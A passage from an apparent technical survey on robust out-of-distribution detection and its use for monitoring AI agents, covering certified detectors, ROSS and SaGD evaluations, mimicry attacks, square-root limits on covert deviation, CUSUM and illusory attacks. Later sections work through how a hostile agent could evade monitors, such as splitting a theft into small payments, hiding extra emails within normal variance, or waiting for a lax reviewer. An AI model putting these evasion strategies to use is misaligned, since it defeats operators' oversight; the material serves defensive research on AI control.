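This limit is never too low, but it can be too high because the calculation lets every unit take its worst value at once, even if no real picture would produce that combination. The excess builds up from layer to layer, so the limits are loose for deep networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues used fairly shallow networks and trained them to keep the calculated limit low on foreign pictures.

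In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 classifier is shown a picture of a chimpanzee, which is not one of its ten classes. They proved that changing each pixel value by up to 0.01 could not raise the classifier's confidence in any class to 22.7%. An even spread over the classes would be 10%. A network trained with ordinary outlier exposure was also unsure about the original picture, but an attack within the same limit made it overconfident.

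To calculate a guaranteed AUROC, they gave each foreign picture the highest confidence the proof allows. The AUROC under the best possible attack lies between this guaranteed figure and the AUROC under the strongest attack anyone has tried. The next table shows results for CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the foreign data, with a budget of 0.01. The networks differ in how many of the foreign training pictures they learned to handle in the worst case.

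| Foreign training pictures with worst-case treatment | No attack | Strongest attack tried | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 22.5% | 0% |
| 40% | 89.6% | 38.2% | 24.8% |
| 80% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| All | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

Improving the guarantee made ordinary detection worse, and even the best guarantee was only slightly above chance. Guarantees were much stronger when the normal and foreign pictures were less alike. With house numbers as the normal data and a budget of 0.03, the guaranteed AUROC was at least 97.3% for each of four foreign datasets.

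Meinke and colleagues reduced the cost with a method called ProoD. It leaves the classifier free to be any network and adds a small second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability p(in|x) that a picture is normal. Only the discriminator needs a proof. ProoD combines the two as

p(y|x) = p(y|x, in) · p(in|x) + (1/K) · (1 − p(in|x))

where K is the number of classes. If the discriminator considers a picture foreign, the combined probabilities are close to an even spread, regardless of how confident the classifier is. Since p(y|x, in) cannot exceed 1, the highest confidence within the budget is at most

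((K − 1)/K) · max p(in|x′) + 1/K

With ten classes, a discriminator whose output provably stays below 0.3 limits the combined confidence to 0.37.

| Normal data | Foreign data | No attack | Strongest attack tried | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 91.5% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| Animals from ImageNet | Aircraft | 99.8% | 67.9% | 67.4% |
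| Animals from ImageNet | Flowers | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |

Under the same attacks, outlier exposure alone had an AUROC of at most 0.4% on all four pairs. ProoD nearly matched outlier exposure in accuracy and ordinary detection. The values in its last two columns are nearly equal, so the attacks were close to the worst case.

Meinke and colleagues found that neither ProoD nor any other method of the time could give a useful guarantee at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. The proof does not rule out that every out-of-distribution image could be accepted at that threshold after a small change.

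ProoD also has a guarantee for inputs extremely far from the training data. As every number in an input is multiplied by an ever larger factor, the model's confidence approaches 1/K for K classes, under a condition that held in every case the researchers checked. Ordinary networks often become more confident instead. The guarantee would be of little help against an agent trying to look normal, which has no reason to produce such extreme inputs.

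### Averaging the score over noise

Interval bounds become too loose for large networks. Smoothing avoids this because it needs only the network's outputs. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, replaced a classifier F with its average over many noisy copies of the input:

G(x) = E[ F(x + η) ], where each number in η is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

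Two similar pictures have similar sets of noisy copies, so G cannot change quickly between them. To see how quickly it can change, take a direction v of length one. The slope of G in that direction is the average of F(x + η) · (v·η)/σ². Since F lies between 0 and 1, the slope is at most the average size of v·η divided by σ². The product v·η is itself normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and its average size is σ√(2/π). Therefore

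G(x + δ) ≤ G(x) + √(2/π) · ‖δ‖₂ / σ

where ‖δ‖₂ is the straight-line length of the change.

Franco and colleagues state their theorem for a highest class probability p above one half. For changes shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, confidence stays at or below p + √(2/π)Φ⁻¹(p). This limit is 0.80 when p is 0.6, but it exceeds 1 and is useless when p is more than about 0.66.

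The guarantee is also weak when an attacker makes small changes everywhere. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR picture by 1/255 produces a change of length 0.22. With σ = 0.25, the slope formula allows a change of that length to raise the confidence by up to 0.69. More noise would tighten the limit but make the pictures harder to recognise.

The proof applies to G, not to the original classifier. Operators can't calculate G exactly and have to estimate it from many noisy copies, so in practice the guarantee holds only with high probability. The complete system, DISTRO, first removes noise from the picture with a diffusion model, then combines a standard OOD detector with a discriminator like ProoD's. Franco and colleagues report that detection measures improved by about 13% on average for CIFAR-10 and 5% for CIFAR-100 compared with earlier approaches.

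### ROSS

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, use noise without trying to prove a guarantee. Their method, ROSS, works with an existing score and requires no retraining. A high ROSS score means that a picture looks normal, the opposite of the convention in the earlier formulas.

ROSS makes 25 noisy copies of a picture and scores each one. It then calculates the median score, S_med, and the median absolute deviation, MAD, which is the median distance of the scores from S_med. The idea is that scores for normal pictures should be fairly stable under noise, while scores for foreign pictures should jump around. However, some very foreign pictures get scores that are stable but low, so ROSS rewards stability only above a gate S₉₅, the value that 95% of normal pictures exceed:

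S_ROSS = min(S₉₅, S_med) + max(0, S_med − S₉₅) · (1 + λ/MAD)

Suppose S₉₅ is 0.60 and λ is 0.05, the value in the main experiments. This short example uses only five noisy copies of each picture. The copies of a normal picture score 0.70, 0.72, 0.74, 0.75 and 0.79. Their median is 0.74 and their MAD is 0.02, so S_ROSS is 0.60 + 0.14 × 3.5 = 1.09. The copies of a foreign picture score 0.50, 0.64, 0.74, 0.80 and 0.86. Their median is also 0.74, but their MAD is 0.10, so S_ROSS is 0.60 + 0.14 × 1.5 = 0.81. A picture with a median of 0.50 would keep a score of 0.50 however stable its copies' scores were.

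Stability was an unreliable signal. In tests without an attack, using a base score called GEN, stability alone separated normal from foreign pictures with an AUROC of 70% on CIFAR-10, but only 34% on CIFAR-100 and 38% on ImageNet, so on those last two datasets the foreign pictures tended to be more stable. There, the full formula improved on the median alone by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Much of ROSS's resistance to attacks may therefore come from the median.

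The main attack used 40 steps of PGD. The next table shows results for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, averaged over the foreign datasets. fDBD estimates how close an image's features are to the boundaries between classes.

| Score | AUROC, foreign pictures altered | Foreign pictures missed at the usual threshold | AUROC, normal pictures altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 3.76% | 99.99% | 27.89% |
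| Energy | 3.24% | 99.99% | 20.79% |
| ODIN | 5.62% | 99.98% | 24.81% |
| fDBD | 17.86% | 99.64% | 35.54% |
| ROSS with softmax | 52.65% | 89.83% | 52.29% |
| ROSS with fDBD | 58.81% | 81.99% | 59.10% |

ROSS did much better than the undefended scores, but its best version still missed 82% of the disguised foreign pictures. On CIFAR-100, no version reached an AUROC of 50% at this budget.

The noise also makes ordinary detection worse. With GEN as the base score and a noise standard deviation of only 0.025, the AUROC was 91.2% without an attack and 18.9% when the attack disguised out-of-distribution images. At the usual noise level of 0.1, these figures were 84.7% and 54.3%. At 0.25, they were 58.8% and 50.5%, so the detector had lost most of its value even without an attack.

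### Which score the attacker targeted

All the ROSS figures in the table come from tests with an attack that does not target ROSS. The attacker follows the gradient of the base score, such as softmax, and ignores ROSS's median, stability bonus and gate. The comparison may exaggerate how much ROSS helps, because the undefended scores are attacked directly and ROSS only indirectly.

In an appendix, Stoica and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the base score gives the attacker a precise gradient, whereas a gradient averaged over noisy copies is itself noisy and offers no advantage at ROSS's low noise level. They also tried attacking ROSS directly with such an averaged gradient, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255 and five noisy copies. ROSS's AUROC was about three percentage points higher than under the indirect attack. They report no such test at 8/255 or with the usual 25 copies.

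The direct attack's weaker result is better evidence that the attack is weak than that ROSS is robust. An attacker who knows how ROSS works can always use the indirect attack, so the best attack on ROSS must be at least as strong. Carlini and Wagner's most resistant detector withstood a first adaptive attack but not a better one. A stronger test of ROSS might raise the median while reducing the spread of the scores, to gain the stability bonus. The 58.81% figure is an upper limit on ROSS's AUROC under the best attack at that budget, and the true value could be much lower.

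Li, Chang and Chen (2025) report much better results for their method, SaGD, in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. They train a network on altered normal pictures and use nearest-neighbour distance as the OOD score. Adversarial training tends to produce a loss that changes sharply with the network's weights, so before each update SaGD looks for nearby weights that make the loss much worse and uses the gradient there. This favours weights that still work well after small changes. Unlike ALOE, SaGD trains without foreign pictures.

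With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, its AUROC averaged 94.8% over one test without an attack and five with attacks at 8/255. With CIFAR-100, the average was 87.6%. These figures aren't comparable with those for ROSS. The attacks came from a standard toolbox for fooling classifiers, and Li and colleagues don't describe any attack on the nearest-neighbour score itself. Their further tests include "adaptive PGD", a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size rather than adapting to the detector.

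The SaGD study's results also suggest that its attacks were a weak test of the detector. On CIFAR-100, SaGD's AUROC was slightly higher under PGD than without an attack (88.1% against 87.3%). The SaGD and ROSS studies both tested ODIN on the same type of network, trained on CIFAR-10, with PGD at 8/255. ODIN's AUROC was 55.2% in the SaGD study, but 5.6% in the ROSS study when the attack disguised foreign pictures. The foreign datasets differed, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. SaGD may well be a good defence, but these results don't show how it would do against an attacker who targets its score.

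### A test of plausibility for claims about detectors

Readers can sometimes tell that a detector's claimed robustness is probably overstated, even without a new attack that defeats it. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a good enough detector of altered pictures could be turned into an equally good classifier of them. Robust classification is a well-studied and very hard problem, so a claim to have built such a detector deserves at least as much doubt as a claim to have built the classifier.

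In this theorem, a detector either labels a picture or rejects it. It is robust on a normal picture x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every picture within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr uses such a detector to build a classifier that never rejects anything:

1. Run the detector on the picture x̂ that arrives. If the detector gives a label, return that label.
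2. If it rejects x̂, search all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that picture.

Suppose an attacker made x̂ by changing x by at most ε/2. The search must succeed, because x is within range and the detector accepts it. The search might find some other picture x′ instead, but the triangle inequality gives

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

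The detector gives the correct label to every picture it accepts within ε of x, so the label of x′ is correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at distance ε/2. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search in the second step would take far too long for a real neural network, so this is not a practical way to build a classifier. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr points to evidence that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than computing power does. If so, even a slow classifier of this kind would be a breakthrough.

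Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors by adding up their reported error rates and comparing the implied classifiers with the best known ones. Twelve implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector, for example, implied 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 10/255, whereas the best classifier reached 59%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only attacks that did not adapt to the detector. The theorem doesn't prove that the 12 claims are false, but researchers later broke many of these detectors with better attacks.

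Certified results fit the theorem well. One classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a separate detector had a proven accuracy of 37% against perturbations of up to 8/255.

The theorem concerns altered versions of normal pictures, which have a correct label. It doesn't directly apply to ALOE or ROSS, because a foreign picture has no correct label for the classifier to recover. It also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr notes that the usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjacent pixels the attacker changes, doesn't obey it.

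### What a certificate covers

For a foreign input z, a threshold t and a budget ε, a certificate for a detector with OOD score s proves that

s(z′) > t for every z′ with ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ε

The certificate covers one input and its close neighbours, and it holds against every attacker, however capable or well informed about the detector. Any other foreign input needs its own calculation and might fail it. The guaranteed AUROC in the experiments summarises these calculations for particular sets of test pictures. A certificate also doesn't help if the detector already misses z before anyone alters it.

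A small distance between two images is a reasonable sign that they show the same thing, since a slightly altered picture of a chimpanzee still shows a chimpanzee. But actions with the same purpose can leave very different records. Suppose an agent that pays suppliers wants to steal $50,000. It could make one large payment to its own account, make fifty small ones, or change a supplier's bank details and wait for the next invoice. A certificate for the single large payment would cover slightly different amounts or times but not the other two plans, so the agent could choose one of those instead.

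Increasing ε until the neighbourhood included all three plans would not solve the problem, because it would also include many honest payments, which the detector would then have to flag. Changing one digit of an account number can also turn an honest payment into theft. Converting the records into vectors with a language model might bring some similar plans closer together, but the agent chooses actions rather than vectors, and nothing guarantees that every plan with the same effect ends up nearby.

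An equivalent guarantee for actions would have to cover everything that achieves the harm. If H is the set of all action sequences that do so, the operators would need to prove that

s(a) > t for every a in H

To prove that a detector flags every harmful action sequence, developers would first have to define the set of those sequences, H, which requires a model of what the agent's actions cause. H could safely include some harmless sequences, just as interval bounds include combinations of values that no picture produces, but it could not leave out a harmful one. Developers would then need to calculate the detector's lowest score anywhere in H. Interval bound propagation can do this for a neighbourhood of pictures because the neighbourhood is a simple range of numbers, but plans involving different tools, text and timing have no such structure.

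The guarantee would also be impossible if a harmful sequence left the same record as an ordinary one, as with the payment to an outdated account, unless the detector flagged both. The agent must also be unable to falsify the record. Otherwise, the proof would apply to the false record and not to what the agent did.

Operators can make the problem much smaller by limiting what the agent can do. An agent with six fixed commands, no free text and at most eight steps has fewer than 2.1 million possible runs. If the score depended only on the commands, operators could compute it for every run and prove that all the harmful runs exceed the threshold. But the proof would require a reliable way to recognise harmful runs, and operators who had one could block those runs directly without using an OOD score.

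## How far an agent can imitate normal behaviour before statistics give it away

A certificate covers small changes to a suspicious act, but an agent can also start with behaviour the detector accepts and look for a way to reach its aim within that behaviour. How far it gets depends on how much freedom normal behaviour allows, which statistical theory can measure.

### Mimicry

Computer security researchers met this problem long before language-model agents existed. Some intrusion detectors monitored a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file or starting another program. One influential design stored every sequence of six consecutive calls that appeared during normal operation and treated any other six-call sequence as an anomaly.

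Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, pointed out that an intruder could look for a harmful sequence that such a detector accepts. They called this a mimicry attack. Let A be the set of all sequences that raise no alarm and M the set of all sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. Mimicry is possible exactly when the two sets overlap:

A ∩ M ≠ ∅

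A detector usually accepts many sequences that nobody has observed. Suppose it checks pairs of consecutive commands. In some normal runs an office agent opens the customer list and then writes a summary, and in others it writes a summary and then sends an email. The detector will accept a run in which the agent does all three in a row, even if no normal run contains that sequence. A detector that checks triples would flag the run if the sequence never appeared in normal runs.

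Operators can use the definition to test their detector. If finite-state machines can describe both A and M, a standard algorithm computes the overlap and returns an example if there is one. In Wagner and Soto's experiments, the computation took less than a second. An empty overlap proves that nothing in M can pass, which is much better evidence than a list of failed attacks. But someone has to define M first, and for an agent with many tools that is as hard as defining the set of harmful action sequences for a certificate.

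Wagner and Soto found a harmful sequence of system calls that the one detector they tested would accept as normal. They used a single attack, program and operating system, did not run the sequence against a protected machine, and thought it unclear how serious the threat would be in practice. They advised designers to record each call's arguments and whether it succeeded, and to keep the database of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible. Both measures narrow the range of behaviour the detector accepts, but they also exclude more honest behaviour.

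### A limit on every detector

A detector that counts can also notice when an agent does ordinary things too often. Let P be the distribution of the records that a normal agent produces over some period, and Q the distribution of those a hostile agent produces. Any detector, however complicated, amounts to a set F of records that it flags. Its false positive rate α is P(F) and its miss rate β is 1 − Q(F), so

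α + β = 1 − [ Q(F) − P(F) ]

Let P be the distribution of records from normal behaviour, Q the distribution of the agent's records, and F the set of records that a detector flags. The detector's false alarm rate is P(F) and its miss rate is 1 − Q(F), so the two rates sum to 1 − (Q(F) − P(F)). The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest value that Q(F) − P(F) can take for any F, so no detector can have a sum below 1 − TV(P, Q). A detector that flags records at random has a sum of 1.

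Total variation is awkward to calculate for long records, but a result called Pinsker's inequality limits it in terms of the KL divergence:

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q) ≥ 1 − √( KL(P‖Q) / 2 )

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, used these steps to study hidden radio transmissions. KL divergence is convenient because it adds up. Suppose a record consists of n independent actions, each with distribution p for a normal agent and q for a hostile one. The probability of the record is then a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

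KL(P‖Q) = E_P[ ∑ᵢ log( p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ) ) ] = n · KL(p‖q)

Suppose that emails normally make up 10% of an agent's actions and that a hostile agent raises this share by a small amount δ. The divergence per action is approximately

KL(p‖q) ≈ δ² / (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) = δ² / 0.18

Suppose also that the agent wants the detector's error rates to sum to at least 0.9. A detector with a false positive rate of 5% would then catch it at most 15% of the time. The bound guarantees this only if √(KL/2) is at most 0.1, so the total KL divergence over the whole period can be at most 0.02 nats. Solving nδ²/0.18 = 0.02 gives δ = 0.06/√n, or 0.06√n extra emails in total. That is 6 extra emails in 10,000 actions and 60 in 1,000,000.

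These numbers are small compared with chance variation. Ten thousand normal actions contain 1,000 emails on average, with a standard deviation of 30, so 6 extra emails are a fifth of a standard deviation. Pinsker's inequality is slightly loose here, and a direct calculation would allow the agent 7 or 8 extra emails.

Above 2 nats of KL divergence, Pinsker's inequality gives no information because its lower bound on the sum of the error rates, α + β, is negative. *Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control via Path Integral Approach* (2023), which studies agents that deviate from a supervisor's policy, uses the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality instead. This inequality implies that α + β is at least ½ · exp(−KL), which is always positive. At 3 nats, for example, the error rates sum to at least about 2.5%.

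### The square-root law

Bash and colleagues studied a radio problem in which a sender transmits to a receiver over a noisy channel while a warden listens and tries to decide whether there is a signal or only noise. They proved that the sender can deliver a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of the channel while keeping the sum of the warden's error rates as close to 1 as the sender likes. If the sender attempts more, as n grows either the warden almost certainly detects the transmission or the receiver can't decode it reliably.

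The emails follow the same square-root law for the same reason. For small deviations, KL divergence grows with the square of the deviation, so an agent that halves its deviation leaves a quarter as much evidence per action. To stay hidden over n actions, it has to shrink the deviation per action in proportion to 1/√n, so its total deviation can grow only in proportion to √n.

An agent becomes detectable if it does not reduce its deviation from normal behaviour. The table shows what happens if it keeps sending emails in 11% of its actions.

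| Actions observed | Extra emails | Standard deviation of the normal count | Lowest possible sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 30 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 95 | below 0.000001 |

The warden can detect transmissions well without knowing the sender's code. In the second half of Bash and colleagues' proof, the warden measures the signal's average power and compares it with a threshold. Operators can likewise notice that an agent is sending more emails without knowing why, but only if they count the emails.

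The square-root law limits how many extra acts an agent can hide, but a single act can still do serious harm. If the agent needs only one extra email, perhaps to send a password to an outsider, the average count rises from 1,000 to 1,001. That is a thirtieth of a standard deviation. Even the best possible test would have false-alarm and miss rates that sum to about 0.99, when guessing would give 1. Observing the agent for longer makes detection harder, because the normal variation in the total grows while the agent still sends only one extra email. To catch it, the operators would have to notice something about the email itself, such as the recipient.

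Bash and colleagues show that the square-root scaling still holds when the warden knows in advance how likely a transmission is. If hostile agents are rare, most alarms will still be false, as with the detectors of hijacked agents.

### Where the law fails

*Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) describes two exceptions, one of which favours the defender. If an act leaves a record that normal behaviour never produces, any use of that act makes KL(Q‖P) infinite. A detector that flags this record never raises a false alarm and always catches the act, but only when it takes place, which may be too late to prevent the harm.

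Operators also can't be sure that an act never occurs in normal behaviour. Even if it is absent from a log of 10,000 normal actions, its true rate could be about 3 in 10,000, which would produce 300 false alarms per million actions. But a detector can still be useful if normal agents perform the act only rarely. If they do it once in a million actions, flagging it every time will raise a false alarm in only 1% of periods of 10,000 actions.

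The other exception favours an agent that can mix its deviant acts so that the detector sees exactly the normal distribution. The divergence is then zero, and more data will not help the detector. In Wang, Wornell and Zheng's example, a silent transmitter produces zeros and ones with equal probability. One of its two signals usually produces a zero and the other a one. If the sender uses the two signals equally often, a warden without the secret key cannot distinguish the output from silence, so the sender can send a number of bits proportional to n instead of √n.

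An agent could exploit any choice that honest agents make at random. Suppose a coding agent normally flips a coin to decide which of two people will review each change. A hostile agent could keep flipping the coin and hold back a flawed change until the flip selects the less careful reviewer. The log of reviewers' names would have exactly the same distribution as before. The operators would have to record something about the changes as well to detect the difference.

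Operators who use such context are harder to fool, but the square root remains. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, give the warden all the information it could physically obtain about other signals on the channel. The warden subtracts its best estimate of those signals and tests what is left. If the remaining noise has variance σ₀², the receiver's noise has variance σ_B², and the sender may use up δ nats of divergence, the number of hidden bits is approximately

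( σ₀² / (σ_B² · ln 2) ) · √(δn)

Better information lowers σ₀², and halving σ₀² halves the size of the hidden message. Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that no other pattern of transmission, such as occasional bursts, can improve on this to first order.

Knowing the agent's task would also help a detector spot extra emails. Suppose that a tenth of the agent's actions belong to correspondence tasks, where 91% of actions are emails, and that only 1% of its other actions are emails. The overall share is still 10%. If the detector knows the task, the agent can hide only between 2 and 3 extra emails in 10,000 actions instead of 6, and 26 in a million instead of 60.

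The proof by Ahmadi and colleagues requires the warden to know the variance of the remaining noise. If the warden can never fully remove its uncertainty about that variance, the sender may be able to hide far more. Operators face a similar problem when they estimate normal behaviour from a short log. With 10,000 logged actions, their estimate of the normal share of emails has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Over a million monitored actions, an agent could then hide about 600 extra emails instead of 60. Beyond that point, the number it can hide grows in proportion to the number of actions, because more data about the agent does not correct an error in the estimate of normal behaviour.

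### Monitoring without a fixed end

The bounds above apply to a detector that examines one record of fixed length, but operators usually watch an agent continuously. CUSUM, which adds up scores over time, is a standard method for this. Let γ be the average number of actions between false alarms. The classical formula for the average delay before CUSUM detects a deviation of fixed size is

delay ≈ log γ / KL(q‖p)

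If γ is a million and an agent doubles the share of its actions that are emails from 10% to 20%, the formula gives a detection delay of about 310 actions. By then the agent has sent about 31 more emails than it normally would have.

*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) considers an adversary that knows γ, the average time to a false alarm, and deviates less from normal behaviour when γ is larger. The classical formula, in which detection delay grows with the logarithm of γ, then no longer holds. The delay can instead grow in proportion to γ, so the average time to a real alarm is of the same order of magnitude as the time to a false one.

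Ramtin and colleagues prove that the standard approximations for CUSUM become exact as deviations shrink towards zero. Under these approximations, an agent whose divergence per action is 1/γ is detected after about 0.46γ actions on average. With γ at a million, the agent could raise its share of emails from 10% to 10.04% and continue for about 460,000 actions, sending about 200 extra emails. These figures are rough, because the proofs cover normally and exponentially distributed observations, not counts. Still, this agent sends about six times as many extra emails as the one that doubled its share, although it takes about 1,500 times as long. Setting γ to 10,000 would reduce its total to about 20 extra emails, but honest agents would then cause a hundred times as many false alarms.

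*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) uses a different method, which limits the total risk of a false alarm over unlimited time. In the main version, the detector starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the agents are not in equilibrium, meaning a state in which no agent could do better on average by changing only its own actions. If they are in equilibrium, the bets make no money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Operators who raise an alarm only when the stake reaches 100 can check it after every action and still have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

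An extension checks whether agents follow a specified policy, which is closer to what operators need, and allows actions to depend on the current state. In the main version, watching for many possible deviations at once requires fairly little extra evidence. With a thousand of them, the stake has to reach 100,000 instead of 100, which takes about 2.5 times as much evidence on a logarithmic scale. The limit on the average detection time grows slightly faster than the inverse square of the deviation, so halving the deviation more than quadruples the limit. Gauthier and colleagues have to specify a smallest deviation worth detecting, because the test may never reliably catch arbitrarily small ones.

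### An experiment with statistically hidden interference

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, measured how much damage an adversary can do while keeping the KL divergence small. Their adversary alters what another agent, the victim, observes, and the victim runs a detector on those observations. The adversary tries to minimise the victim's reward subject to

KL( normal runs ‖ runs under attack ) ≤ ε

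where a run consists of everything the victim observes and does. If ε is zero, nothing in the victim's record can reveal the attack.

A one-step task shows how an adversary can lower a victim's reward without changing how often the victim observes each state. The world is in state 1 with probability ⅓ and in state 2 with probability ⅔, and the victim chooses an action based on the state it observes. Without interference, its expected reward is 1. An adversary that always reports the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the victim then observes state 1 two-thirds of the time, which reveals the attack over many runs. If the adversary instead always lies about state 1 and lies about state 2 half the time, the victim observes state 1 a third of the time, as it would without interference, and its expected reward is ⅙.

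The main experiments used four simulated control tasks. The victim's detector combined PEDM, which predicts each state from the previous state and action, with CUSUM, and was tuned to flag 3% of normal runs. The table gives the share of runs flagged, followed by the victim's average reward.

| Task | No attack | Undisguised attack | Attack with limited KL | Attack with zero KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
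| Pendulum | 3.2%; −189 | 100%; −1,387 | 3.6%; −980 | 3.0%; −1,205 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 3.2%; 500 | 100%; 9 | 3.7%; 11 | 3.1%; 30 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged running) | 3.1%; 2,595 | 100%; −1,644 | 0%; −241 | 2.9%; 6 |
| Hopper (one-legged hopping) | 2.8%; 958 | 95.6%; −762 | 1.6%; −261 | 3.1%; 679 |

The detector flagged nearly every undisguised attack, but it flagged disguised attacks about as often as normal runs, or less often. Disguise barely weakened the attack in CartPole but weakened it substantially in Hopper, where the attack with zero KL divergence reduced the victim's reward by only 29%.

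Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed ten graduate students videos of the pendulum and the pole and asked whether each system was the same as in an introductory video. The students called 34% of the normal videos suspicious, 32% of the videos of attacks with limited KL, and 81% to 83% of the videos of two kinds of undisguised attack. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest difference between the first two figures.

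The results for limited KL are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers adjusted ε to this detector's sensitivity on each task and estimated the divergence only roughly, so a different detector might have caught some of the attacks. The attack with zero KL has a firmer basis. The starting positions in these tasks are symmetrical, so a mirror image of the true start is just as likely as the start itself. The adversary showed the victim the mirror image and simulated normal physics from there, so no detector that sees only those observations could do better than guessing.

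That adversary, however, controlled everything the victim saw and knew the physics of each task. An agent is in a similar position only if it writes its own logs or can alter them. If a separate program records its actions, the agent has to choose actions that both look normal in the record and achieve its aim. Franzmeyer and colleagues doubt that detection software is enough on its own and recommend protecting the channels through which observations arrive.

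### What the agent has to know

The lower bound on error rates holds even for a detector that knows the exact distributions of normal and hostile behaviour. An OOD detector has only a sample of normal behaviour and no description of hostile behaviour, so it will usually do worse. But the agent may not know enough to deviate from normal behaviour as far as the bound allows.

To imitate normal behaviour, an agent has to know the distribution of normal actions, and learning it from examples takes a lot of data. If there are K kinds of action and the agent estimates their frequencies from N examples, its imitation will diverge from normal behaviour by about (K − 1)/(2N) nats per action, even before it does anything harmful. With 100 kinds of action, an agent that wants to fake 1,000 actions and keep the total divergence within 0.02 nats would need about 2.5 million examples.

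Normal behaviour is easier for an agent to imitate when the reference consists of its own past runs, because it can carry on as before and add only the deviation. A reference taken from a separate trusted policy is harder to imitate. But honest agents also differ from a trusted policy, which probably contributed to the mixed results on Polynomaly.

The agent must also know which features the detector scores, or else keep all of them normal at once. If it keeps its emails at 10% of actions but sends the extra ones at unusual hours, a detector that records the time may catch it. Random audits can also examine details that no routine log includes. Keeping the detector secret gives only limited protection, though. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on image detectors worked almost as well without the detector's parameters.

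Real actions are not independent, since an agent that has just opened a file is likely to edit it next. *Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control via Path Integral Approach* explains that the total KL divergence is still the sum, over all steps, of the divergence between the two policies' choices given the current state. Similar square-root laws hold for hiding messages in files, and Bash and colleagues note that others have extended these laws to data in which each symbol depends on the one before.

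But dependence between actions changes how many extra actions the agent can hide. Suppose emails come in batches, so that a task of ten actions consists entirely of emails with probability 10% and otherwise contains none. The number of emails in 10,000 actions then has a standard deviation of 95, instead of 30 for independent emails, and the agent can hide about 19 extra emails instead of 6. It also has to send them in batches of ten, because a single email in the middle of another task never happens in normal behaviour.

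Operators can decide what counts as normal, which affects how far an agent can deviate undetected. In *Deception in Supervisory Control* (2019), a supervisor gives the agent a reference policy and watches for departures from it. Among the policies that complete the supervisor's task with the required probability, the supervisor looks for the one that forces even the best-disguised agent to diverge the most. In the email example with independent actions, operators could tell the agent to combine its messages. If that cut emails from 10% of actions to 1%, the agent's room for extra emails in 10,000 actions would fall from 6 to 2.

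## Whether staying close to normal behaviour limits the harm

An agent that evades the detector still has to look normal, and perhaps an agent that looks normal can't do much harm. If so, the detector protects its operators even when it never raises an alarm. This fallback argument has three premises:

1. To pass the detector, the agent has to stay close to the reference behaviour.
2. The reference behaviour does little harm.
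3. Any behaviour close to the reference behaviour also does little harm.

A clean record isn't enough to establish the second premise, because normal behaviour can include common but harmful acts, such as payments to an outdated account, and a rare disaster may not have happened yet. The third premise is a theorem for one measure of closeness but false for several others. The first premise therefore has to hold for the measure that makes the third true, but a detector's threshold usually doesn't enforce closeness by that measure.

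### A limit on the likelihood ratio

Let π₀ be the trusted policy, π the untrusted one, and c(x) the harm done in a trajectory x, which is never negative. Suppose that no trajectory is more than 1/q times as likely under π as under π₀. Then

E_π[c] = ∑ₓ π(x) c(x) ≤ (1/q) ∑ₓ π₀(x) c(x) = (1/q) E_π₀[c]

The untrusted policy's expected harm is at most 1/q times the trusted policy's. If 1/q is 10 and the trusted policy causes a disaster in one run in a million, the untrusted policy causes a disaster in at most one run in 100,000. The bound holds however hostile or capable the agent is, and operators don't need to know which trajectories are harmful.

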